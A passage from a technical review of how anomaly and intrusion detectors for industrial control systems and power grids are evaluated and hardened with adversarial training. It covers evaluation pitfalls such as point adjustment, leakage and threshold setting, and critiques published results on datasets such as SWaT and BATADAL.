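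Even the lower scores may be too high, because the dataset has a separate recording session for each kind of attack. A model can learn to recognise the session instead of the attack, and none of the four divisions prevents this.

Leakage does not always show in a summary score. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared a shuffled split of network connections with one that kept each capture file whole. Shuffling raised attack recall from 80.6% to 93.5%, but macro-F1 hardly moved (88.0% against 88.4%). An evaluator who checked only macro-F1 would have missed the inflated recall, which evasion tests rely on.

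### Scaling and tuning on the attack days

Information can also leak through scaling. In *Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, an earlier version of their LSTM study, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) rebuilt a published SWaT detector based on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. F1 was 0.81 when they scaled the test data by its own mean and standard deviation, as the original paper had done, but 0.28 when they used the mean and standard deviation of the training data. Much of the normal data from the attack days lies outside the range of the training days, especially for the chemical sensors, and scaling the test data by its own statistics hides this difference. A live detector can't scale its data that way because it would need the mean of readings that have not arrived yet.

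They also warned about tuning. Every SWaT detector in their comparison, including their own, had either used statistics from the test data or had its settings chosen for the best F1 on the whole attack set. To measure the effect, they split the attack days into five consecutive segments and tuned their LSTM's alarm settings on one segment at a time. On the last segment, the LSTM scored 0.642 with settings tuned on that segment and 0.372 with settings tuned on the first.

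A random validation sample does not solve the problem. When Zizzo and colleagues tuned on a random 20% of 50-second pieces and tested on the rest, F1 was 0.817, almost exactly the same as when they tuned on all the data. The random pieces came from the same attacks as the test data, so they could not show how the detector would handle a new attack.

One attack also dominates the SWaT recording. It lasts almost ten hours, contains more than 63% of all attack records, and is among the easiest to detect. A detector that caught this attack and missed all the others would still have a recall above 0.63. Baseline results should therefore include the number of separate attacks detected as well as the share of attack windows detected.

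### Point adjustment

Many papers on anomaly detection apply a correction called point adjustment before they calculate F1. If the detector flags at least one time step within an attack, the scoring software counts every step of that attack as detected. The argument for it is that an operator needs only one warning. Here an attack lasts from step 4 to step 8, and the detector flags steps 2 and 7:

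| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector's output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After adjustment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before adjustment, one of the detector's two alarms is correct and it finds one of the five attack steps, so precision is 0.5, recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.29. After adjustment, five of the six flagged steps are correct and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.91. F1 rises because adjustment counts the correct alarm at step 7 as five detected steps, while still counting the false alarm at step 2 as one step.

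The criticism goes back to *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021), which showed that even random anomaly scores can reach state-of-the-art results after adjustment. SWaT's long attacks make this easy. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) reports an average attack length of 1,560 seconds and a maximum of 35,900.

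A "detector" that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random in one second out of every thousand hits an attack of n seconds with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That probability is 79% for an attack of average length and practically 100% for the longest attack, which makes up about 66% of the attack seconds. Hitting the longest attack alone is enough to raise adjusted precision to 0.99 and adjusted F1 to at least 0.79, despite roughly 395 false alarms. Without adjustment, F1 would be about 0.002.

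Real models benefit too. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, published both versions of the score for ten methods. Four of their SWaT results, in per cent, are:

| Method | Recall | F1 | Adjusted recall | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MtsCID | 0.73 | 1.43 | 73.75 | 84.21 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 65.26 | 78.31 | 74.35 | 84.61 |
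| TSMixer | 65.34 | 78.36 | 90.85 | 94.51 |
| STAGER (their own) | 78.55 | 87.29 | 90.50 | 94.31 |

MtsCID correctly flagged about 40 of some 5,460 attack records, but adjustment raises that count to about 4,030. This puts it level with k-nearest neighbours, a simple distance-based method that correctly flagged nearly 90 times as many records before adjustment. Adjustment also puts TSMixer slightly ahead of STAGER, which scored nine points higher without it.

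The consequences are worse for evasion tests, because an attacker can hide all but one second of a ten-hour attack without changing adjusted recall. The detector then appears to have resisted the evasion completely.

If one warning per attack is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which combines precision over time steps with recall over whole attacks. In the ten-step example it gives 0.67. A stricter variant of point adjustment counts an attack as detected only if an alarm sounds within the attack's first k steps, which suits plants where a late warning is useless.

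### Setting the threshold

Papers often report results at the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data. An operator cannot find that threshold without labels for attacks that have not happened yet. Choosing thresholds this way also makes the comparison between two models unfair, since each gets its own false-alarm rate. If the undefended model raises false alarms in 0.2% of normal windows and the defended one in 3%, part of any gain in recall comes from the more sensitive threshold, and the undefended model could get that part by changing its own threshold.

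The alternative is to choose the false-alarm rate first. The evaluator runs the detector on held-out normal data, sorts the scores, and picks the threshold that the chosen share of windows exceeds. For one day of normal data at one decision per second, a 1% rate puts the threshold just below the 864th highest score. If the alarm rule includes a waiting time or a running sum, the evaluator must count the alarms that the complete rule raises. The evaluator then sets a separate threshold for the defended model in the same way, using the same normal data with the defence switched on, because some defences, such as randomised smoothing, raise the false-alarm rate.

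When the rate is very low, there may be too few high scores to estimate it by counting. Boggia and colleagues describe the peak-over-threshold method, which fits a statistical distribution to the highest scores and extrapolates from it.

Zizzo and colleagues set thresholds without any attack data. They mixed some out-of-place readings into normal validation data, to allow for ordinary variation, and used the most extreme running sums as limits. F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.771. It recovered to 0.811 when they no longer counted alarms raised just after an attack as false, because the plant is often still disturbed at that point. Setting thresholds without attack data therefore reduced F1 modestly, and much of the reduction depended on when an attack counts as over.

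The false-alarm rate on new data will not match the target exactly. Hoque and colleagues set their 14-bus thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the measured rates were about 6% and reached 8% on individual splits. Papers should therefore report each model's measured rate next to its recall.

### What a false-alarm rate means in the control room

A rate becomes meaningful once it is multiplied by the number of decisions. The table shows false alarms per day:

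| One decision every | Decisions per day | At 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 4,320 | 864 | 86 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 432 | 86 | 9 |
| 120 seconds | 720 | 36 | 7 | 0.7 |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 864 false alarms a day when a detector makes one decision per second. On real grid-control traffic with 120-second windows, Hoque and colleagues measured a rate of 2.4%, or about six false alarms per eight-hour shift. They say a deployed detector would need a much lower rate.

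False alarms tend to come in runs, so 864 flagged windows may reach the operator as far fewer events. Evaluators can count both windows and events, provided they apply the same merging rule to both models. At one decision per second, one false alarm a day is a rate of about 0.001%. A single held-out day is far too short to measure that rate, since it would contain only about one false alarm.

### Repeated runs and overlapping test windows

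A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so training the same design with different seeds produces different detectors. Lee and colleagues averaged five runs per method. On WADI, MSHTrans, an established method, had an unadjusted F1 of 53.1% ± 5.6 points. With that much variation, a five-point gain from one run of each model could easily be luck.

Reporting only the best run can make a comparison even less reliable. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested random scores on 250 single-signal recordings, using the metrics that have replaced point adjustment. On one of these, affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on 11% of the recordings, and the best of ten attempts did so on 60%. For the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises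 precision and recall over all thresholds, the figures were only 2% and 5%. Both models should have the same number of seeds, and the report should include every run.

More seeds don't make up for having few attacks in the test data, and overlapping windows make the test set look larger than it is. Using recordings of human movement, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) found in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* that a 75% overlap between neighbouring test windows gave almost four times as many windows as no overlap, but less than twice as much information. In simulations with two equally accurate models, a standard test that should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time did so 16.9% of the time. Windows that advance one second at a time overlap by far more than 75%. A confidence interval for recall on SWaT is more trustworthy if it comes from resampling whole attacks, with both models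 scored on the same resampled attacks.

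## Adversarial training for classifiers with labelled attacks

Adversarial training is the most direct way to harden a classifier. During training, an attack algorithm searches for perturbations that fool the current model, and the model learns from the perturbed windows with their correct labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of attacks and defences for industrial networks, lists adversarial training among the most widely used defences. The review found that retrained models generally recovered their performance, but how much they recovered varied with the type of model and the strength of the attack.

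### Minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training windows. Mądry and colleagues replaced each window's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the labelled windows (x, y), and Δ is the set of perturbations the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's optimisation problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's.

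The toy classifier from the first section shows how adversarial training changes a model. Its weights are 3, −2 and 4, so a perturbation of size ε can lower the score by up to 9ε. The attack window scored 0.6, so any ε above 0.067 can hide it. To resist ε = 0.1, training must raise the scores of attack windows relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It does this by shifting weight from inputs that differ only slightly between normal operation and attack to inputs that differ strongly.

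Training can't teach a classifier to separate windows that the attacker can make identical. If an attack's only trace is a tank level 15 mm below normal, an attacker with a budget of 12 mm can reduce the visible gap to 3 mm. With a budget of 15 mm, the attacker can remove the gap entirely, leaving the classifier nothing to detect.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so PGD approximates it. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and the training loss then understates the worst-case loss. The objective also needs a label for every window, and a detector trained only on normal data has no attack windows to perturb, as *Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model* (2024) points out.

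### The training loop

One update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of windows with their labels.
2. Add a small random change, within the budget, to every value the attacker can alter.
3. Run the current model on the result and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values. The weights stay fixed.
4. Move each alterable value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
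5. Pull any value that has moved beyond its budget back to the limit, clip it to the sensor's physical range, and restore the original readings of all signals outside the attacker's control.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for example ten times.
7. Run the model on the perturbed windows, or on a mixture of perturbed and clean ones, and update the weights using the original labels.
8. Discard the perturbed windows and take the next batch.

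Steps 4 and 5 amount to

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · m ⊙ sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

where m is 1 for values the attacker can change and 0 for the rest, and Π enforces the limits. For the threat model in the second section, m would be 1 only for the analogue sensors behind the first PLC. Because step 7 uses the original labels, the label-preservation conditions apply in training as well as in testing.

The loop perturbs overlapping windows separately, which makes the training stricter than necessary and may reduce accuracy on clean data. Keeping a perturbation consistent across windows is only a limited obstacle for an attacker, though. Fink and colleagues computed a single perturbation for 16 overlapping windows of one recording, and it made the classifier choose the wrong class throughout the targeted stretch.

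### How gradients reach the early readings

Step 3 needs a gradient for every row of the window, including the first. In an LSTM the output depends on the last hidden state, so the gradient has to travel back through the network one row at a time. Along the cell state, each step back multiplies it by a forget gate:

∂C(L)/∂C(t) ≈ f(t+1) ⊙ f(t+2) ⊙ … ⊙ f(L)

Here L is the number of rows. The approximation leaves out paths through the gates. If the forget gates average 0.9, the factor for the first row is 0.31 in a 12-row window but 0.00003 in a 100-row window. If they average 0.99, the 100-row factor is 0.37. A GRU behaves similarly, with the forget gate replaced by the share of the old state kept at each step.

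In a convolutional network, the gradient passes back through layers instead of time steps. The six-layer TCN described earlier reads 127 rows. Its first row is six layers from the output, whereas in an LSTM that row would be 126 recurrent steps away. The CNN that Fink and colleagues studied averages its filter outputs over the whole window, so every row has a short path to the output.

Vanishing gradients only partly weaken PGD, because the sign function ignores the gradient's size. A reading with a gradient of 0.000001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. Problems arise when the gradient is so small that rounding errors determine its sign, or when it rounds to zero and the reading stops moving. Even then the attack loses little, because a small gradient means that a small change to that reading has little effect, unless a larger change would alter the gates and let the reading affect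 the output again.

Confident predictions cause a more serious failure. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of attack and y is 1 for an attack window. Once an attack window's score passes about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds p to 1 and the gradient is zero for every reading. PGD then adds only its random starting noise to the window, and the training log misleadingly shows excellent robustness. A simple safeguard is to have PGD lower the score directly, before it is converted to a probability, and to log how many input values have a zero gradient.

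Enough gradient usually reaches the input for an attack to lower a detector's accuracy. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* tested an undefended LSTM and GRU on windows of consecutive network connections. One FGSM step cut accuracy from 96% to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU, and PGD exposed further weakness.

### The price of more steps

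Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. With ten steps, each update therefore needs about eleven forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. If a detector normally trains in an hour, ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven hours, and running it with five seeds takes more than two days.

The measured increase in training time can be smaller. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 minutes per epoch (one pass through the training data) for an undefended network and 2.8 minutes for one trained with ten-step PGD. Both networks have only two hidden layers, so data handling probably took up much of the time in both cases. Detection took 0.8 milliseconds per input with or without the defence, because the attack runs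 only during training.

The number of steps and the step size need to match the budget, ε. A value that randomly starts at one edge of the allowed range has to move 2ε to reach the other edge. With ε = 0.3 and ten steps, the step size must be at least 0.06.

### Catastrophic overfitting after one-step training

Using FGSM instead of PGD reduces the computation to about two passes per update, but accuracy under a PGD attack can suddenly drop to 0%, even on the training data. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

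*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows catastrophic overfitting in an image classifier trained with FGSM. Around epoch 13, accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The model had overfitted to FGSM, the weaker attack, rather than to the training set.

In an invented example, a detector gives an attack window a probability of 0.95. Moving a reading by 0.05 lowers the probability to 0.2, but moving it by 0.1 returns it to 0.95. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 takes a single step and misses the dip, while PGD takes smaller steps and reaches it. One-step training encourages such dips because it measures the loss only at the point FGSM reaches. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this failure as gradient masking, since the gradient no longer points towards the inputs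 that fool the model.

*Fast is better than free* recommended starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent the collapse and helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. The collapse occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so small detectors can fail this way too. The paper's remedy, GradAlign, penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the budget. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes, including better starting points and stronger perturbations without the projection step, but argues that they do not adequately explain the mechanism.

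All of this evidence comes from images. An engineer training a plant detector can protect against collapse by running PGD, a multi-step attack, on held-out attack windows after every epoch and logging recall under both FGSM and PGD. If FGSM recall jumps while PGD recall falls towards zero, the run has collapsed, and the engineer can return to the last good checkpoint. *Fast is better than free* used a similar check on a small batch of training data to stop early. If a paper both trains and tests only with FGSM, its results cannot reveal the collapse.

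### Budget, mixture and classes

A training budget that is too small leaves the model exposed to larger changes. A budget that is too large makes subtle attacks harder to distinguish from normal operation, which lowers recall on clean data or raises false alarms. Protection may not extend to other attack algorithms either. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, another review, cites an adversarially trained detector with about 98% accuracy under FGSM, PGD and saliency-map attacks but 71.56% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack searches for the smallest change that works, normally without a fixed ε, so part of the drop may come from larger perturbations.

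Some training schedules raise ε gradually so that the model learns the task before it trains on the hardest inputs. Nasir and colleagues raised it in equal steps to 0.3 over 20 epochs. With this schedule, the model trains at the full budget only in the last epoch, so a few more epochs at the final value would be sensible. Drawing ε at random for each batch is an alternative when the attacker's real budget is uncertain.

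The objective above uses only perturbed windows. Nasir and colleagues instead averaged the losses on clean and perturbed inputs with equal weight. A plant detector receives unperturbed normal data nearly all the time, so its false-alarm rate on clean data is a strong reason to keep clean windows in training. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned a fully trained model on perturbed windows. They say this gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch, but their published experiments do not include that comparison.

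Perturbing only attack windows in training may not be enough, even though an attacker who wants to avoid detection alters only those. FGSM and PGD make neighbouring readings jump up and down, and if only attack windows contain this pattern, the model can learn to detect the pattern instead of the attack. Recall under PGD will then be very high, but the model may miss an attack disguised by a smooth drift of the same size.

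Perturbing normal windows as well removes the shortcut and trains the model against induced false alarms, but makes the task harder. Suppose an attack shifts a tank level by 20 mm and the perturbation budget is 12 mm. Perturbed attack windows stay at least 8 mm from clean normal ones. If the normal windows can also move by 12 mm, the two groups overlap, and the model cannot classify all the windows correctly from that signal.

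### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model already misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a perturbation can push across the decision boundary. If a detector's recall is 90% on clean attack windows and 60% under attack, the natural error on those windows is 10% and the boundary error is 30%.

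Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives for the perturbation term, the loss for one window is

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )

The first term is the clean loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the perturbation, which is zero when the two agree. PGD chooses δ to maximise this divergence, and β weights stability against clean accuracy.

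If perturbation lowers an attack window's predicted attack probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the clean loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. The total loss is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.97 with β = 6, and in the second case nearly all of it comes from the divergence term. Training on the perturbed window alone would give a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

TRADES has a single setting that balances clean performance against robustness, which is useful when the control room has fixed the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. A drawback is that its robustness term ignores the label. If the model scores a clean attack window as normal, this term favours scoring the perturbed version as normal too, and only the clean loss penalises the mistake.

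### Adding a fixed file of adversarial examples

In many papers, adversarial training means a simpler procedure. The researchers attack the baseline model once, add the perturbed inputs to the training data and train a second model. Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues do this in *From Hardening to Understanding* (2026), using FGSM and PGD examples at ε = 0.01 on two public network-traffic datasets.

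The second model has different weights and therefore different weak points, which nobody attacks during training. Mądry and colleagues judged a related defence, training on examples computed on similar networks, ineffective against a white-box attacker because PGD still reliably finds inputs that fool the trained network. A fixed file of adversarial examples can help against replayed or transferred perturbations. Anyone judging a claim of adversarial training should check whether the attack runs on the current weights at every update.

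In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a fixed set of adversarial examples made from SWaT data. They generated the examples by attacking a small neural network with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which ranks the inputs by how strongly each one pushes the model towards the wrong class and changes only the most influential ones. They made 112,480 examples from the four days of SWaT data that contain attacks, merged them with 410,400 normal records and trained three detectors based on decision trees. They then tested the detectors on the original recording of those four days.

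The headline result is 95% accuracy on real attack data not used in training. The published counts tell a less impressive story:

| Detector | Attack records found, best run (of 53,900) | False alarms (of 396,019) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 34,060 (63%) | 0 | 95% |
| Single decision tree | 31,973 (59%) | 65 | 95% |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 88% |

The paper also reports a recall of 1.0 for gradient boosting, with "normal" as the positive class, which means that no normal record raised an alarm. Gradient boosting's recall of attacks was 63%, about what a detector would score by finding only the ten-hour attack that dominates the SWaT recording. The single tree was also erratic, finding only 46 attack records in the run that the paper presents as average.

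The test data were "not used in training" only in a narrow sense, because Mustafa and colleagues made the training examples by perturbing records from the same recording, so the detectors had already seen altered copies. The random forest may have learned to recognise the changes JSMA makes, which would explain why it detected none of the unaltered attacks.

The study tests whether a classifier can learn to recognise attacks from perturbed copies of them. It does not test evasion, because nobody attacked the retrained detectors. None of the three detectors is a sequence model. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* cites another case where retraining on JSMA examples recovered only about 6% for a random forest and 11% for a single decision tree.

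### Preprocessing inside the training attack

Fink and colleagues applied the full adversarial training loop to their CERN classifier, which uses two radiation signals to determine whether a crystal is correctly aligned with the particle beam. The perturbations represent sensor noise and beam fluctuations rather than an intruder's actions, but the method also applies to plant data.

The model under attack included the per-window normalisation discussed earlier, the zeros that the software adds to fill short windows, and a formula for the allowed perturbations:

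x̂ = x₀ + σ(x₀) · (ε_com · u_com + ε_ind · u_ind)

Here x₀ is the raw window and σ(x₀) is the standard deviation of each signal. Both signals share u_com, because a change in the beam affects both, while u_ind differs between them. PGD adjusts the u values between −1 and 1, using gradients computed through the normalisation. Real signals could therefore produce every perturbed window. A water plant could use the same construction for several sensors that respond to one pump.

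Leaving out the preprocessing made robustness look much lower than it was. When PGD could alter the zeros used as filling, the attack software reported a robust accuracy (the share of windows whose class the attack failed to change) of 71.6%. When Fink and colleagues ran the same altered windows through the real preprocessing, 91.9% withstood the attack. With a plain budget on the normalised input and no constraints, the software reported 9.5%, compared with 76.7% after the real preprocessing. If the attack used in adversarial training had the same fault, much of the effort would go into inputs that cannot occur.

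The table compares the original model with the fine-tuned one on 296 test windows. Budgets are in standard deviations.

| Budget (common + separate) | Original | Fine-tuned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.05 + 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.10 + 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| 0.20 + 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% | 18.6 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 18.6% is in percentage points and occurs at the largest perturbation budget, which is twice what Fink and colleagues consider a conservative upper bound on sensor noise. At that bound, the gain is 6.8 points, or about 20 windows. Clean accuracy rose by only one window. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of training better than most, because the architecture and test set stayed the same and PGD attacked each model directly.

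### Results from power systems and network traffic

Vignes, Sri Harini and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems*, trained an LSTM on simulated grid data that combined network traffic with physical measurements. The test set had 405 normal records and 90 anomalous ones. FGSM at ε = 0.02 reduced accuracy from 99.80% to 95.15%. An LSTM trained on both clean and FGSM-perturbed data reached 99.39% under the same attack and found 87 of the 90 anomalies. This means it classified 21 more records correctly than the original model did under attack. Both training and testing used FGSM, which is a one-step attack.

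The results of the added PGD test look wrong. Accuracy and F1 are identical to three decimal places with and without the attack at each of three budgets. Clean accuracy also falls from 91.2% to 85.1% as the budget grows, although the size of an attack cannot affect a clean score. The perturbations may never have reached the model, so the table is not evidence of robustness to PGD.

Asif, Mali and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection for PMU-Enhanced Power Grids*, report a much larger gain on the IEEE 39-bus system. Under FGSM at ε = 0.05, two undefended detectors, a CNN-LSTM and an RNN-LSTM, fell to 48.6% and 42.1% accuracy. Their own detector combines an LSTM with a generative adversarial network, in which one network imitates the data and another tries to spot the imitations. After adversarial training, it kept 95.0% accuracy. But the comparison doesn't include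 an undefended version of that detector, so the gain could come from the architecture rather than the adversarial training.

The error counts raise a larger doubt. They imply that recall rose under adversarial perturbation, from 83% to 91% for the CNN-LSTM and from 99.0% to 99.8% for the RNN-LSTM. Accuracy collapsed because false-alarm rates reached about 81% and 96%, respectively. The perturbations hid almost no attacks, so the experiment measured resistance to induced false alarms, not to evasion. For the defended detector, the counts and accuracies imply about 13,750 test windows at ε = 0 but 3,400 at ε = 0.05, which is inconsistent if both results come from the same test set.

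*ADVIS-G* (Acharya, Al Sardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more moderate figure for a smart-grid classifier that reads network sessions converted to images. Adversarial training raised macro-F1 from 0.5 to 0.7 under an iterative attack with a perturbation of 0.1. The original classifier scored more than 0.96 on clean data.

Nasir and colleagues used UNSW-NB15, a public set of network connections labelled normal or attack, and standardised the features. They compared an undefended network, one given standard adversarial training, and their own variant, LARAR, which adds penalties on how far a perturbation shifts the hidden layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.3.

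| Model | Clean | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Adversarially trained | 94.9 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| LARAR | 95.0 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 |

Adversarial training roughly tripled accuracy under PGD without reducing accuracy on clean data. But guessing at random between the two classes would give 50% accuracy, so even the best defended model is unusable at this budget.

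The PGD test is also too weak. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1 from its random starting point. If the gradient keeps its direction, values end up on average only about 0.09 from the original in the harmful direction, compared with 0.3 for FGSM. This probably explains why one-step FGSM damages both defended models more than PGD. PGD with more or larger steps would probably lower their accuracy further.

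LARAR beats standard adversarial training by about 4.5 points, but the explanation for this gain is doubtful. The method multiplies each layer's sensitivity by a learnable weight and adds the product to the loss, so training should reduce the sensitivity. But training can also reduce the loss by lowering the weights, which fell from 1 to about −19. When a weight is negative, greater sensitivity lowers the loss. Measured sensitivity still fell during training, so the improvement presumably came from the other terms in the loss.

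## Adversarial training for detectors that learn only from normal data

Adversarial training for classifiers uses labelled attacks, but developers of a normal-only detector can adapt it to normal windows by using the prediction or reconstruction error as the loss. PGD then perturbs normal windows to raise their error, so the detector learns to avoid false alarms. An attacker evading detection instead lowers the error of attack windows, which this training never includes.

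Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, wrote both cases as one loss for an autoencoder:

L = y · ‖X̂ − X‖

X is the input, X̂ is its reconstruction, and y is 1 for normal inputs and −1 for anomalies. PGD maximises L, so it raises the reconstruction error of normal inputs and lowers that of anomalies. A test can include both kinds of input, but training uses only normal data, so y is always 1 in training.

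### How the training changes attack scores

Suppose an autoencoder checks how far a tank level deviates from the level that the flows imply. It reproduces a share k of any deviation, so its error is (1 − k) times the deviation. Normal windows deviate by up to 4 mm, and an attack deviates by 20 mm (all numbers in this example are invented). A perturbation of 5 mm can raise a normal window's deviation to 9 mm and cause a false alarm. Adversarial training reduces the error on such windows by raising k from 0.2 to 0.6.

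| | Undefended | Trained, old threshold | Trained, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, clean normal window | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Error, perturbed normal window | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Error, attack window | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Threshold | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Change needed to hide the attack | 15 mm | 10 mm | 15 mm |

With the old threshold, the false alarm disappears but the attack becomes easier to hide. Lowering the threshold in line with the normal scores brings back both the 15 mm and the false alarm, because training has only rescaled the scores. Training helps against evasion only if it shrinks the errors of normal windows more than those of attacks.

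The example assumes that the network must reproduce the perturbed window. Many methods instead train it to recover the clean window from the perturbed one. This favours a small k, because the network should ignore the perturbation. A small k leaves a larger error on attacks. *ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) trained an autoencoder this way on images of the digit 8. When given a 1, it output an 8, so the error was large. An ordinary denoising autoencoder reproduced the 1 perfectly. Robust training can therefore improve the detection of anomalies that nobody has disguised.

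Disguised anomalies are much harder to defend against. Lo and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so guessing gives 0.5. When PGD perturbed both normal and anomalous images, the ARAE model's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.133 on handwritten digits. A plain autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.051, and adversarial training on normal images raised it only to 0.357. On photographs of manufactured items, some of them defective, the same training raised AUROC under attack from 0.032 to 0.053.

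Their own method also restricts the autoencoder's compressed representation to a few patterns learned from normal data. It reached an AUROC of 0.706 on the digits but only 0.243 on the manufactured items. The test perturbs normal and anomalous images together, so AUROC doesn't show how much of any gain comes from resisting evasion and how much from avoiding false alarms.

### Hardness of evasion on a simulated water network

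An experiment on infrastructure data did test evasion separately. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, trained an autoencoder on normal data from BATADAL. It scores one hourly record of 51 features at a time, so it is not strictly a sequence model, but the training loss would work for one:

L = ‖X − Dec(Enc(X\*))‖² + λ‖Enc(X\*) − Enc(X)‖²

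Enc compresses a record, Dec reconstructs it, and X\* is X after PGD has perturbed it against the current model. The first term trains the model to reconstruct the clean record. The second, the latent term, trains it to keep the compressed representation stable when the input changes. Salehi and colleagues introduced this loss, which is used here with λ = 0.091.

To test the detector, Flatscher and colleagues reversed the sign in PGD and tried to hide all 407 attack records in the test set. They set no ε and let PGD run for up to 10,000 steps. Their main measure, hardness of evasion, is the average Euclidean distance between an attack record and the nearest altered version that the detector scores as normal, divided by the number of features the attacker could change. They also counted failed evasions, the records that PGD could not hide.

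| Features open to change | Distance, undefended | Distance, trained | Failed evasions, undefended | Failed evasions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (100%) | 0.01229 | 0.02154 | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| 37 (75%) | 0.01138 | 0.00820 | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| 25 (50%) | 0.00688 | 0.01069 | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| 13 (25%) | 0.00180 | 0.02100 | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| 1 (2%) | about 0 | about 0 | 60.9% | 58.2% |

When the attacker could change every feature, the average distance rose by 75%, yet PGD hid about 18 more records. The average can rise even as more records are hidden because it covers only successful evasions. Suppose two attack records can be hidden at distances of 1 and 2, and a third cannot be hidden at all. The average is 1.5. If training leaves the first two unchanged but makes it possible to hide the third at a distance of 6, the average doubles to 3, although no record has become harder to hide.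 Flatscher and colleagues found that training did make it possible to hide some attacks that could not be hidden before. Counting the records hidden within a given distance avoids this problem.

The near-zero distances in the last row suggest that most of the records counted as hidden were ones the detector missed anyway. If so, the undefended detector catches about 61% of attack records before any perturbation and the trained one about 58%, and the missed records lower every average in the table. Among the records that each detector would have caught, the share that PGD failed to hide fell from 37% to 31% with adversarial training.

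Flatscher and colleagues set each model's threshold to maximise F1 and do not report the false-alarm rates, which may differ between the models. A lower threshold alone makes evasion harder, as in the tank example, because the attacker has to reduce the error further.

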